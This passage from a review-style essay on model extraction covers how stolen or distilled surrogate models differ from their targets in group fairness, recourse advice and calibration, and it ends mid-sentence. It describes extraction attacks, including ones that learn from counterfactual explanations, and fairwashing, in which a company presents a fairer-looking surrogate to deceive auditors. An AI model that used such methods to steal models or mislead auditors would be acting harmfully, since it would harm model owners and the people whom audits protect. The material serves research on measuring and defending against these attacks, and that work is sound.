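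A surrogate can have high fidelity within a group simply because the target rejects nearly everyone in that group. For such a group, an evaluator should also check how many of the target's few approvals the surrogate reproduces.

One-sided answers also complicate a test in which Balagopalan and colleagues copied a fairer law school model. They report that the decision tree's average fidelity gap between racial groups fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points when the fairer model replaced the original target. But they had trained the original on data with equal numbers of passes and fails, and the fairer model on the raw data, where 95% of students pass. With an ordinary target trained on the raw data, the gap was only 3.9 points, so the comparable drop is from 3.9 to 0.8, which is still a clear improvement.

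The evidence also includes models that did not copy one another. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues, 2024) cites three studies in which equally accurate models disagreed more about some demographic groups than others. Surrogates of one target all learn from its answers, which might reduce these differences, but some cases will still lie near the decision boundary and some groups will still have little data.

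### Uneven fidelity can leave approval rates unchanged

A surrogate can have low fidelity on a group and still approve the same share of it as the target does. If the surrogate changes 10% of the group's decisions from approval to rejection and another 10% from rejection to approval, fidelity is 80% but the approval rate stays the same. Black and colleagues make the same point about equally accurate models, whose disagreements about individuals often don't affect how a demographic group is treated overall.

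A copy can change the difference between two groups' approval rates even when its fidelity is the same for both. Suppose fidelity is 95% in each group, and the changed decisions are all new approvals in group A and all new rejections in group B. The difference between their approval rates then shifts by ten percentage points.

Balagopalan and colleagues prove the general relationship. Code an approval as one and a rejection as zero, and subtract the target's answer from the surrogate's for each person. The result is +1 for a new approval, −1 for a new rejection and 0 for a match. If r_A and r_B are the averages of these numbers in the two groups, then

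surrogate's parity gap = target's parity gap + (r_A − r_B)

where both gaps are A's approval rate minus B's. The surrogate preserves the statistical parity gap exactly when the two averages are equal. The same formula works for the equal opportunity gap if we average only over people who truly qualify.

The table gives their results for the neural network targets, in percentage points. The change is the average absolute value of r_A − r_B over repeated runs. For the law school data, the fidelity difference and the change are also averaged over all pairs of racial groups.

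| Data and groups | Target's parity gap | GAM: fidelity difference | GAM: change in parity gap | Tree: fidelity difference | Tree: change in parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 16.1 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Bar exam, by race | 13.7 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Intensive care, by sex | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Reoffending, by race | 21.8 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

The formula also holds when the models output probabilities. If the researchers used probabilities here, the changes are in average predicted probabilities rather than approval rates.

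On the income data, both surrogates were less faithful for one sex than the other, yet they kept almost all of the target's parity gap. The GAM for reoffending had nearly even fidelity across groups, but its parity gap differed from the target's by more than the fidelity difference. For intensive care, the tree changed the gap by 1.9 points, almost as much as the target's gap itself, so the copy could have nearly removed the gap or nearly doubled it, depending on the direction of the change.

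Uneven fidelity may matter even when the parity gap stays the same, because one group then faces less predictable decisions. Ganesh and colleagues argue that, under Canadian law, hiring decisions that are more arbitrary for a protected group can count as discrimination. They are writing about choosing between equally good models, but replacing a target with a surrogate raises a similar problem.

### Fairwashing: choosing a copy that looks fairer

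Unlike the studies above, *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) examines a deliberate attempt to change the group gap. In its hypothetical scenario, a company has to explain the decisions of its unfair model. The company trains many simple surrogates, picks one that agrees with the model but has a smaller group gap, and presents it as the explanation.

Their method produces rule lists, which are chains of if-then rules that end in a default answer. It searches for lists that minimise

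(1 − β) · disagreement + β · unfairness + λ · number of rules

Unfairness here is the size of the statistical parity gap. A higher β makes the search favour fairer lists, and a higher λ makes it favour shorter ones. Aïvodji and colleagues tried 12 combinations of these settings on each dataset and generated 50 lists for each combination. They then chose the list with the highest fidelity among those with at most half the target's unfairness.

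On Adult, the chosen list had 90.8% fidelity and a parity gap of 5.8 points, compared with 13 points for the target. On data about reoffending, the gap fell from 17 points to 8, but fidelity was only 74.8%. A copy that labels about one person in four differently from its target would fail the usual test of a successful theft, so Adult is the more relevant case.

The trick works because changing a small share of decisions can close a large gap. If the smaller group makes up a third of the population, raising its approval rate by 7.2 points requires changing only 2.4% of all decisions. The Adult list disagreed with its target on 9.2% of people, more than enough for a change of that size.

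In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues repeated the test with more datasets, model types and fairness measures. For three types of target and all four fairness measures, they could train a logistic regression that was less than half as unfair as the target. Its fidelity was above 92% on Adult, 96% on bank marketing data, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on credit card default data.

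Halving the parity gap is more impressive on COMPAS, where the targets had gaps of 24 to 28 points, than on credit card defaults, where the gaps were only two or three points and halving them meant a change of about one point. The surrogates had similar fidelity and fairness on people outside their training data, so an auditor would probably not expose the manipulation by testing on a fresh sample.

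Aïvodji and colleagues also report that these surrogates carry over to other models. In one example on Adult, a surrogate had 95% fidelity to the neural network it imitated and 93% to 95% fidelity to three other models whose answers were not used to build it. However, the fairness rule in that example capped the difference in false positive rates at five percentage points, and the neural network's difference was six, so there was almost no unfairness to hide. The example better supports the claim that a surrogate can closely match models that nobody queried to build it.

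A thief could use the same method, because adding a penalty for the parity gap requires only the target's answers and each person's group, not true labels. The thief might want a fairer product than the target or one that favours a particular group, and an overall fidelity score might not reveal either choice. Sampling variants by dropout, as in the 2026 experiment, may miss such a copy because it doesn't search for one. The 2021 fairwashing study searched for such copies by minimising unfairness at each of several levels of fidelity. It found a wider range of parity gaps on Adult than on COMPAS, so the risk depends on the data as well as the fidelity score. The study's surrogates were deliberately simple, and fairwashing shows what a thief could do, but not how often an ordinary theft has this effect.

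### Auditing a hidden model through a copy

An auditor may instead want to use a surrogate to learn whether a hidden model is unfair. The fairwashing studies show why the auditor shouldn't accept a surrogate from the model's owner, even a high-fidelity one.

An auditor who trains the surrogate independently avoids deliberate manipulation but not accidental changes. In the table above, surrogates of the income model would have given a good estimate of its parity gap, while those of the bar exam model would have been off by four or five points on average. To check whether a surrogate's estimate is accurate, the auditor needs the target's answers for a sample of people from each group. But with those answers, the auditor can calculate the gap without the surrogate by counting the target's approvals. A surrogate is more useful for finding out which features cause the gap.

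Recovering the target exactly would solve the problem. The attack by Khouna and colleagues can do this for decision trees and random forests when its assumptions hold. An exact copy has the same group gaps as the target on any population, even for groups the auditor thinks of only later.

A surrogate that only imitates the target's answers has no such guarantee. At 93% fidelity, its approval rate for a group that makes up a third of the population could differ from the target's by up to 21 percentage points.

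### Distilled and compressed models

Companies often cut running costs by training a smaller model on a large model's answers, which is called distillation. The large model is the target and the small one is the surrogate. Distillation resembles theft more closely than explanation does, because the surrogate is meant to replace the target. But the owner has the original training data and usually trains the surrogate partly on the true labels.

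Distillation can raise average accuracy while making the worst results worse. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) compared distilled models with models of the same design trained only on true labels. On ImageNet, distilling one network into another of the same size raised average accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6. On Adult, distilling a random forest raised average accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered it by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 for Black women.

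The ten worst classes can be different for the two models, so we can't conclude from the ImageNet figure that any particular class lost 2.6 points. The figure also compares the distilled model with one that never learned from the target, so it measures what distillation adds to ordinary training. To find out who gets a different decision after a theft, one would compare the surrogate with the target.

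Lukasik and colleagues did make that comparison, on a version of CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, in which some classes had very few training images. They sorted the classes into ten sets by the target's accuracy. In five sets, the target was on average more confident in a wrong class than in the right one, and the surrogate was generally less accurate than the target on those sets. They conclude that the surrogate inherits and amplifies the target's confident errors.

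A group can therefore have high fidelity because the surrogate repeats the target's mistakes about it, and an evaluator has to measure errors separately.

Distillation doesn't always cause this harm. It improved both average and worst-class accuracy on the ordinary versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and even on a version of CIFAR-10 with rare classes. *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (2022) describes training methods that can give the surrogate higher worst-class accuracy than the target.

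*What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, 2024) compared surrogates with their targets. Using five training runs of each model, it tested whether each class's accuracy, relative to the model's overall accuracy, differed between surrogate and target. For one pair of networks on ImageNet, 314 of the 1,000 classes differed significantly at the lowest setting of a parameter called temperature, and 86 did at the highest of the usual settings.

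They tested each class at the 5% level, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would appear to differ even if distillation changed nothing. The 314 is far above that, but the 86 is much less striking. On CIFAR-100, chance alone would produce about five, and they found between 6 and 15. The ImageNet surrogates were also fairly loose copies. The target was 76.1% accurate and the surrogates 69% to 71%, so their labels must have differed from the target's on at least 5% of images.

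Temperature (T) controls how much the surrogate learns from the target's less likely answers. The target's raw scores are divided by T before the softmax function turns them into probabilities, so a higher T makes the probabilities more even. A thief who receives only labels can't make this adjustment, but one who receives precise probabilities can do so by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to one.

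Mohammadshahi and Ioannou also measured gaps between demographic groups. One task was to recognise smiling faces in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and another was to classify posts in HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. Their equalised odds gap is the larger of the between-group differences in true positive rate and false positive rate, not their sum. All figures in the next table are percentage points. The last column uses a temperature of 10 for CelebA and 9 for HateXplain.

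| Data and groups | Measure | Target | Small model, true labels only | Surrogate, temperature 1 | Surrogate, high temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, age | Statistical parity | 9.41 | 10.60 | 9.97 | 8.86 |
| CelebA, age | Equalised odds | 4.69 | 6.11 | 6.02 | 4.98 |
| HateXplain, gender | Statistical parity | 1.10 | 2.87 | 2.74 | 0.76 |
| HateXplain, gender | Equalised odds | 1.63 | 4.79 | 4.35 | 1.28 |
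| HateXplain, race | Statistical parity | 1.64 | 3.16 | 3.02 | 1.16 |
| HateXplain, race | Equalised odds | 1.13 | 6.41 | 6.18 | 2.99 |

At temperature 1, every gap was wider than the target's, and most were close to those of the small model that had never seen the target's answers. At high temperature, four of the six gaps were narrower than the target's. The improvement stopped at temperatures of 20 and above, because the target's probabilities became almost uniform.

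The two HateXplain surrogates in the table had almost the same accuracy (73.60% and 73.73%), but their equalised odds gaps between racial groups were 6.18 and 2.99 points. A routine training choice can therefore halve or double a group gap with almost no change in accuracy. This doesn't prove that two equally faithful copies can differ this much, because equal accuracy doesn't imply equal fidelity.

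Other kinds of compression, such as pruning (which deletes some of the weights) and quantization, start from the target's own weights, which a thief who can only send queries doesn't have. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou report that Hooker and colleagues found in 2020 that such compression consistently worsened the unequal treatment of underrepresented groups, and that a small subset of the data carried a disproportionate share of the errors. If a model derived from the target's weights can change in this way, similar average accuracy is weak evidence that a surrogate trained from scratch doesn't differ from the target in the same way.

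### Measuring fidelity and errors for each group

These studies support reporting fidelity for each group, along with the direction in which decisions change. Suppose an evaluator compares a bank's target model with a surrogate on 4,000 applicants.

| Group | People | New rejections | New approvals | Fidelity (95% interval) | Change in approval rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,600 | 36 | 36 | 98% (97.5% to 98.4%) | 0 points (−0.5 to +0.5) |
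| B | 400 | 22 | 8 | 92.5% (90% to 95%) | −3.5 points (−6.2 to −0.8) |

Overall fidelity is 97.5%, but the copy's decisions differ from the target's nearly four times as often for group B as for group A, and most of group B's changed decisions are new rejections. The difference between the groups' approval rates shifts by 3.5 percentage points, with an interval from 0.8 to 6.2.

The intervals for approval rates account for both models having judged the same people. With n people, u new approvals and v new rejections, the standard error of the change is √(u + v − (u − v)²/n) / n. If half of group B is approved, treating its two approval rates as coming from separate samples would give a margin of about seven points, too wide to distinguish the change from sampling error.

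If the true outcomes are known, the evaluator can also count errors. Suppose 15 of the 22 people in group B with new rejections would have repaid, and five of the eight with new approvals would also have repaid. The surrogate then makes 18 new errors and corrects 12 of the target's. If 200 people in the group would repay, the approval rate among those 200 falls by five percentage points, with an interval from about 0.7 to 9.3.

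Published group figures often lack such intervals. Balagopalan and colleagues give standard deviations over five repeated runs, but these do not fully account for the limited size of the test set, which was about 615 people for reoffending. If two groups were equal in size and each had 99% fidelity, chance alone could easily produce a fidelity difference of 1.5 points, more than the 0.6 points they found for the GAM.

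The evaluator should also choose the groups in advance, because with many small groups the lowest score will often look bad by luck, and a fresh sample would give a better estimate for that group. Repeating the extraction several times, as Mohammadshahi and Ioannou did with distillation, shows whether the same groups do worse each time. To find out whether the theft caused the change, the evaluator needs a model of the same design trained on true labels. In the HateXplain results, most of the extra unfairness at temperature 1 also appeared in such a model, so it came more from the small model and its training data than from the copying.

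## Recourse studies: whether the same advice works on the surrogate

A surrogate can agree with its target on every applicant in the reference set and still reject people who follow the target's advice. Baltz and colleagues mention this risk but don't measure it. The closest evidence comes from models that learned the same task without copying each other, such as a lender's old model and its retrained replacement. In those studies, the advice that required the least of applicants often stopped working after a change to the model as small as a new random seed.

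### The same labels but different advice

Suppose a bank scores income (x₁) and savings (x₂) from 0 to 10. The target approves an applicant when x₁ + x₂ is at least 10. The surrogate ignores savings and approves when x₁ is at least 5. The reference set has six applicants, at (2,2), (3,3) and so on up to (7,7). Both models reject the first three and approve the last three, so fidelity is 100%.

The table shows four changes that the applicant at (4,4) could make.

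| Change | New application | Target | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise savings to 6 | (4,6) | approves | rejects |
| Raise income to 5 | (5,4) | rejects | approves |
| Raise income to 6 | (6,4) | approves | approves |
| Raise both to 5 | (5,5) | approves | approves |

If the bank tells her to save more and she does, she passes the target model but fails the surrogate. Raising her income to 5, the easiest change that the surrogate recommends, has the opposite result. Two of the changes work on both models, so the outcome also depends on which advice she gets.

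Income and savings are equal for everyone in this reference set, so the labels don't show how much weight the target gives each one. Any rule that approves when w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂ is at least 5 has 100% fidelity, for every w between 0 and 1. The target has w = 0.5 and the surrogate has w = 1. An attacker could discover the difference by sending the target one invented applicant at (4,6), but not by adding more applicants whose income and savings are equal.

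Recourse depends on the decision boundary in places where the reference set may have no data. Advice that requires the smallest change puts people just past the target's boundary, where a similar model is most likely to disagree. Suppose the target approves anyone who owes less than $9,000 and the copy approves anyone who owes less than $8,990. Hardly any applicants owe an amount in between, so fidelity is close to 100%. But if the lender tells people to reduce their debt to $8,999, the copy rejects everyone who does so.

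The share of advice that fails can exaggerate the harm, because someone whose advice fails may need to pay off only another 10 dollars. Judging the harm also requires knowing how much more people would have to do.

### Linear models and random forests

*On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) tested whether advice from one model works on others with similar error rates. It used two credit datasets, Give Me Some Credit, with 10 features, and HELOC, with 23 features and 8,291 complete records on US homeowners who applied for credit lines.

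They trained linear models and random forests with many different settings and compared models whose error rates were within about five percentage points of each other. They then generated advice from one model and tested whether it worked on the others, including models of the other type.

Two of the paper's three methods for generating advice look for the smallest change that gets an approval. The third uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns what typical data look like, to find an approved application that resembles real ones. Its advice carried over better in every comparison except the one that tested advice from forests on linear models in HELOC, where it did slightly worse. The paper shows the validity rates only in plots.

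One applicant in the paper had made three payments 30 to 59 days late and four payments over 90 days late. The advice from one of the smallest-change methods was to reduce the payments 30 to 59 days late to two, but also to make two payments 60 to 89 days late, up from none. The advice from the other was to own −0.13 real estate loans. The autoencoder's advice was to have no late payments and change little else. That is much harder, but other credit models are also likely to approve someone who always pays on time.

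On both datasets, the autoencoder's advice required larger changes, measured by how far an applicant would have to move relative to other applicants. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that with a perfect model of the data, such advice requires a change at most twice as large as the smallest one. They expect the difference to be larger in practice.

They also derive an upper bound on the average cost of satisfying two models at once. One term in the bound is the difference between the models' scores for people whom at least one of them rejects, and the bound doesn't depend directly on the models' overall error rates. Fidelity, by contrast, also counts people whom both models approve, who don't need recourse.

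### Retrained neural networks

In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021), Black, Fredrikson and colleagues published validity figures for neural networks on six datasets, three of them about credit. For each dataset, they trained a base network and generated advice from it. They then trained 100 more networks with different random starting weights, and another 100 with the same starting weights but one record missing from the training data.

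The table gives the share of advice that still worked after the starting weights changed. The numbers in brackets are the average distance between the original input and the advice, and are comparable only within a column.

| Method | German Credit | HELOC | Taiwanese Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total change | 44% (1.33) | 57% (0.24) | 22% (1.56) |
| Gradient search for a nearby change | 39% (1.02) | 89% (0.32) | 76% (0.75) |
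| Autoencoder | 65% (7.15) | 85% (1.35) | 80% (4.24) |
| Smallest total change, then Stable Neighbor Search | 93% (3.40) | 100% (1.71) | 96% (3.50) |
| Gradient search, then Stable Neighbor Search | 88% (3.03) | 100% (1.79) | 89% (2.78) |

Removing a single training record also invalidated 41% of the advice on German Credit and 30% on each of the other two datasets when the method searched for the smallest total change.

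Stable Neighbor Search, the paper's own method, starts from existing advice and looks nearby for a point where the network is confident and its output changes slowly. This made the advice much more reliable, but the total change required was 2.2 to 7 times as large as the smallest one.

Asking people to make larger changes doesn't reliably help. In a linear model, moving further past the boundary always makes an approval safer, but a neural network's boundary can bend, so someone who moves away from one part of it may get closer to another. Across all five basic methods, the size of the recommended change explained at most 17% of the variation in how often the advice failed, and no more than 6% on five of the six datasets.

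We can't tell from these results how often advice would fail on a stolen model. The retrained networks had the same architecture and training settings as the original and almost the same data, which few attackers can match, so a surrogate's boundary could be further from the target's than theirs were. It could also be closer, because a surrogate learns from the target's answers and the retrained networks did not. The published results don't include how often the networks agreed on ordinary records, so we can't say what level of fidelity went with these failures.

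Black and colleagues point out that finding a counterfactual explanation is mathematically the same problem as finding an adversarial example, so the earlier Fashion-MNIST experiment by Jagielski and colleagues gives a hint about real surrogates. The models in that experiment disagreed on about a third of the adversarial examples, so if those examples had been advice, about a third of it would have failed. However, a person can't change their finances as freely as an attacker can change pixels, so the failure rate for real advice could be quite different.

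### The cost of sturdier advice

A lender can try to give advice that will still work if the model changes, usually by choosing a set of possible replacement models and finding the smallest change to the application that a given share of them would approve. This can rule out advice that would work on the target. In the income and savings example, an application that every rule in the family approves must have at least 5 for both. Someone at (4,4) who can't save more therefore has no advice that works for every rule, although the target would approve her if she raised her income to 6.

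Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) argue in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* that more robust advice in general leaves people who differ from the majority with fewer options and widens the gaps between groups. This is because it steers people towards regions where approved cases clearly outnumber rejected ones, and those regions tend to reflect how the majority behaves.

Their experiment consisted of 7,020 runs across 39 datasets, three algorithms for generating robust advice and three kinds of model, from logistic regression to small neural networks. In each run, they trained a model on data from one half of a dataset and generated advice for the people it rejected. They then trained 100 possible replacement models on resampled data from the other half, kept those with similar losses, and measured how much of the advice still worked on them.

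One proposal is to have applicants and the model's owner share the burden of keeping advice valid when the model is replaced. An owner with several equally good replacements can deploy one on which more of the earlier advice still works, so applicants don't have to make such large changes. A thief with several similar surrogates could do the same, and might want to if the aim is to win over the target's customers.

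The set of possible replacements matters too. Studies often include every model whose weights are close to the original's, but Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi show that this set can contain models that perform badly. For a study of theft, the natural choice would be the surrogates that real attacks produce.

One of the algorithms they tested, *ElliCE* (2026), uses Rashomon sets to generate the advice. Three other papers address recourse when several good models exist: *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (2025), *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) and *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (2026).

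Advice can fail even if the population stays the same. In their 2024 paper on Canadian law, Ganesh and colleagues argue that this can happen simply because several good models exist. They add that people whose predictions vary most between such models also face the most uncertainty about recourse, because a model update is more likely to change their result.

### Whether an applicant can object to the choice of model

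Sokol, Kull and colleagues (2022) argue in *Cross-model Fairness* that a rejected loan applicant might have grounds to complain if an equally good model would have approved her. When several models perform equally well, the lender has no performance-based reason to prefer the one that rejects her, so her rejection depends on an arbitrary choice. She can then ask for the most favourable decision that any of the models would give. The researchers compare this to the presumption of innocence, under which a person gets the benefit of the doubt when the evidence isn't convincing.

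One reply is that switching to a model that approves this applicant can mean rejecting someone else whom the first model approved. The lender could avoid this by giving each person the best decision available from any of the models, but that can make the decisions less accurate. When Sokol and colleagues tested this on two credit datasets and the Adult census data, it hurt performance, especially with flexible models.

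In the small example by Marx and colleagues, four classifiers are each 75% accurate, and every person gets a positive label from at least one of them. Giving everyone their best result would approve all 100 people and lower accuracy from 75% to 50%, because only half of them belong in the positive class.

A favourable decision from one model is also weak evidence if most of the others disagree. Sokol and colleagues compare the models to jurors whose votes we might want to count. In the same example, only one of the four classifiers is wrong about any given person, so a majority vote would be right about everyone.

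Lenders can also reduce the number of conflicts. Sokol and colleagues suggest allowing only models that fit what we know about how the data arise, which would make the choice of model less arbitrary. They also discuss having the system abstain when models disagree and send the case to a human.

This argument is harder to make about a stolen model. The applicant would first have to show that the surrogate is as good as the target, and fidelity can't establish that. The lender also never chose between its own model and the thief's.

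I would expect someone who has spent months following a lender's advice to complain more strongly if that lender rejects her with a new model than if a rival company rejects her with a stolen surrogate. The rival never promised her that the advice would work, but its rejection would still show that the surrogate can't replace the target for her purposes.

### Surrogates that learn from the advice

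Recourse advice can also help attackers, because it reveals where the target's decision boundary is. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) examines a problem with the simplest such attack, in which the attacker adds each counterfactual explanation to the training data as an ordinary approved application.

The lender, for example, approves anyone who owes less than 9,000 dollars. An attacker submits applications with debts of 12,000 and 15,000 dollars, and each time the lender advises reducing the debt to 8,999. Training tends to place the surrogate's boundary midway between the nearest approved and rejected examples, here 8,999 and 12,000, so it might end up around 10,500. The surrogate would then approve someone who owes 10,000 dollars, but the target would reject them.

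Dissanayake and Dutta call this a decision boundary shift. The shift is worse when a service gives advice only to rejected applicants, as most lenders would, because the approved examples are then right next to the target's boundary, while the rejected ones can be far away.

In this example, all of the target's advice works on the surrogate, because anyone who reduces their debt to 8,999 dollars is well below the surrogate's limit. But the surrogate's least demanding advice is to reduce the debt to just under 10,500 dollars, and the target rejects everyone who does only that. The measured transfer rate would therefore be 100% or zero, depending on which model's advice is tested on the other.

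In an earlier attack, Wang and colleagues reduce the shift by requesting a counterfactual of each counterfactual to get points on both sides of the boundary. This works only if the service also gives counterfactuals to approved applicants. Dissanayake and Dutta instead change the training so that the surrogate's boundary stays close to the counterfactuals. They report higher fidelity than with the simple attack on Adult, COMPAS, HELOC and a dataset on credit card defaults. Such a surrogate should also preserve the target's recourse better, at least near the counterfactuals used in training, but they measure success by fidelity.

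They also prove a result about fidelity on uniformly random inputs. The line from an application to its nearest counterfactual meets the boundary at a right angle, so each counterfactual reveals the direction of a small piece of the boundary. If the approved region is convex with a smooth boundary, an attacker can combine n such pieces into a surrogate. With d features, its expected disagreement with the target shrinks at a rate of

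n^(−2/(d − 1))

At this rate, halving the disagreement takes twice as many counterfactuals with three features, 32 times as many with 11, and about 2,000 times as many with the 23 features in HELOC.

The guarantee applies to fidelity on uniformly random inputs, which can differ greatly from fidelity on real applicants. In the income and savings example, fidelity is 100% on the six applicants but 75% on inputs drawn uniformly from 0 to 10.

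Random inputs can still miss a problem with recourse, so the advice itself has to be tested to find out whether it transfers. With the debt limits of 9,000 and 8,990 dollars, the two models would disagree on only about one in 100,000 random debts between zero and a million dollars, although all the advice fails.

### A test for recourse transfer

Extraction studies rarely test whether the same recourse advice works on the surrogate, even when the attack uses such advice. Oksuz and colleagues reviewed 13 extraction studies that exploit explanations and found that researchers mostly measure fidelity, task performance and the number of queries. Fewer studies compare the target's explanations with the surrogate's.

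A simple test would start with the people whom both models reject. Write B for this group, aₜ(x) for the application that person x would submit after following the target's advice, and aₛ(x) for the one based on the surrogate's advice. One can then report two shares beside fidelity:

target's advice that works on the surrogate = (1/|B|) · Σ 1[s(aₜ(x)) = approve]

surrogate's advice that works on the target = (1/|B|) · Σ 1[t(aₛ(x)) = approve]

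Both sums run over the people in B. This excludes people whom only one model rejects, because fidelity already counts those disagreements. The first share is essentially the "validation rate" that Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi use for model updates, with a surrogate in place of the updated model.

The next table shows hypothetical results for a bank that gives advice on paying off debt. The last column is for a model of the same design that the evaluator trained on true outcomes instead of the target's answers.

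| Measure | Surrogate | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 97% | 93% |
| Target's advice that works on this model | 240 of 400 (60%) | 208 of 400 (52%) |
| This model's advice that works on the target | 300 of 400 (75%) | 216 of 400 (54%) |
| Median extra repayment when the target's advice fails | 150 dollars | 900 dollars |

Despite its 97% fidelity, the surrogate would reject two in five people who followed the target's advice. The advice works for the other 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 65%, so sampling error alone doesn't explain the failures. But most of the people rejected are close to approval, and half of them would need to pay off no more than another 150 dollars. The independent model, which copied nothing from the target, has a similar share of failures, but they are much more expensive to fix. Comparing failure rates alone would make the surrogate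 look only slightly better than the independent model.

The evaluator has to use the advice that applicants would receive, or at least apply the same method to both models. In the income and savings example, if the target always recommends saving more, none of its advice works on the surrogate. If it recommends the nearest approved application in straight-line distance, which is (5,5) for all three rejected applicants, all of its advice works on the surrogate. Advice chosen from the surrogate by this nearest-application method fails on the target in all three cases.

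An owner who suspects theft already has the target's advice and can test each recommendation on the suspected surrogate with two queries. The first checks that the surrogate rejects the original application, and the second checks whether it approves the changed one. Testing the surrogate's advice on the target is harder, because the owner would need the surrogate's weights, access to its advice service, or many more queries to work out what it would recommend.

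## Surveys, benchmarks and deployed services: which measures are used and whether they agree

Studies of model theft rarely test recourse, and more than half of those on image classifiers don't report fidelity either. They usually report accuracy. Language models answer in free text, so researchers measure textual similarity instead of label agreement. Similarity scores can fall sharply while accuracy stays the same. The best-known figures on copying deployed models are counts of queries and accounts, which don't show how accurate a copy is or how closely it matches its target.

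### What studies of image classifiers report

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues list the measures reported in 44 earlier papers on stealing image classifiers. The table gives the counts separately for attacks that use only artificial images and attacks that use at least some real ones.

| Measures reported | All papers | Artificial images only | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 26 | 13 | 13 |
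| Fidelity only | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Both | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Total | 44 | 14 | 30 |

Accuracy appears in 38 papers and fidelity in 18. Only one of the 14 papers that rely on artificial images reports fidelity, although surrogates trained on such images had lower fidelity in Oliynyk and colleagues' own experiments.

So the criticism that fidelity proves too little applies to a minority of these papers. Most of the others report accuracy, which limits fidelity only loosely, so they provide even less evidence of how similar the two models are.

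The August 2025 methodological review by Oliynyk and colleagues covers 47 papers on image classifiers and finds no measure that all of them report. Twelve of the papers report transfer scores for adversarial examples. The review leaves out papers that measure only transfer, so it understates interest in that measure.

Oliynyk and colleagues also sort attacks by what the attacker knows: whether the surrogate has the target's architecture (two options), what kind of data the attacker has (four), and what the target returns (three). This gives 24 categories, and they consider a comparison fair only between attacks in the same category. The largest category contains at most 11 of the 47 papers reviewed, and a quarter of the categories contain none.

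Missing details make the papers even harder to compare. Only seven of the 47 report whether the target started from pretrained weights, and 18 report this for the surrogate. Readers of the other papers can't tell how much of a surrogate's quality came from pretraining rather than the theft. The evidence is also narrow, because all but two of the papers attacked classifiers for CIFAR-10, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, which are collections of very small images.

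Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that researchers report the copy's accuracy and fidelity, along with the target's accuracy. They also advise keeping a dataset's standard test set intact and comparing attacks on the same target or on targets that perform about equally well. Using comparable targets is particularly important for fidelity, because more accurate targets tend to produce higher fidelity scores.

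These recommendations would make attacks easier to compare. But accuracy and fidelity are both averages over a test set, so an evaluator who followed the recommendations could still miss differences between the copy and its target in recourse or in decisions about a small group.

### Whether fidelity goes with transfer, explanations and calibration

An attacker who wants to fool the target needs adversarial examples that work on the target as well as on the copy. High fidelity is weak evidence that they will, because adversarial examples lie just across the decision boundary, where ordinary test inputs are rare. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, agreement was far lower on adversarial examples than on test images.

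Transfer scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline. One of the papers in the 2025 review tested eight limits on how far each pixel could change, from 0.05 to 0.90. If pixel values run from zero to one, a change of 0.90 can turn a black pixel nearly white, and almost any model would fail on a picture altered that much. A high score at that setting therefore doesn't show that the surrogate resembles the target. If 60% of the adversarial examples made on a surrogate fool the target, but 55% of those made on an independently trained model also do, the theft has raised the attacker's success rate by only five percentage points.

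The 2025 review also cites evidence that transfer is higher when surrogate and target have the same architecture. Two surrogates with equal fidelity but different architectures may therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to someone planning further attacks.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study by Yan and colleagues that trained surrogates on the target's predictions and on maps of which pixels mattered to each prediction. Adding the maps raised accuracy by up to 1.25 points on MNIST and 9.25 on CIFAR-10, so learning which pixels the target relies on can also help a surrogate with the task. But in another of their studies, simple changes to the explanations altered the surrogates' accuracy by at most 0.65 points. A surrogate trained on distorted explanations can evidently reach much the same accuracy.

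Matching labels don't guarantee matching explanations either. In the earlier example of income and savings, the two models gave every applicant the same label, although only one of them used savings.

Calibration can differ just as much. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match outcomes, so that 80% of the applicants given an 80% chance of repaying do repay. Suppose a target gives each of 1,000 applicants an 80% chance of repaying, a surrogate gives each a 99% chance, and 800 repay. Both models approve everybody, so fidelity is 100% and both are 80% accurate. But the target predicts 200 defaults and the surrogate only ten. A lender who set interest rates from the surrogate's probabilities would charge far too little.

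An attacker who receives only labels gets no direct information about the target's probabilities. An evaluator can check whether the copy's probabilities differ from the target's by comparing them on the same inputs. True outcomes are needed only to decide which model is better calibrated.

### Comparing models that answer in text

Language models can give the same answer in different words. A model whose output is partly random may not even match its own earlier response to the same prompt. Exact agreement would therefore be too strict a measure for most prompts.

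Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six extraction methods. Each method sent 1,000 queries to the target, Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available Meta model with 70 billion parameters. Every surrogate started as the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

They measured capability as average accuracy on six public tests of knowledge, common sense and arithmetic. For fidelity, they gave both models 3,000 other prompts and compared the responses with a score called BERTScore. It uses a separate language model to represent each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It then matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other. If P is the average similarity for the surrogate's words and R the average for the target's, the score is

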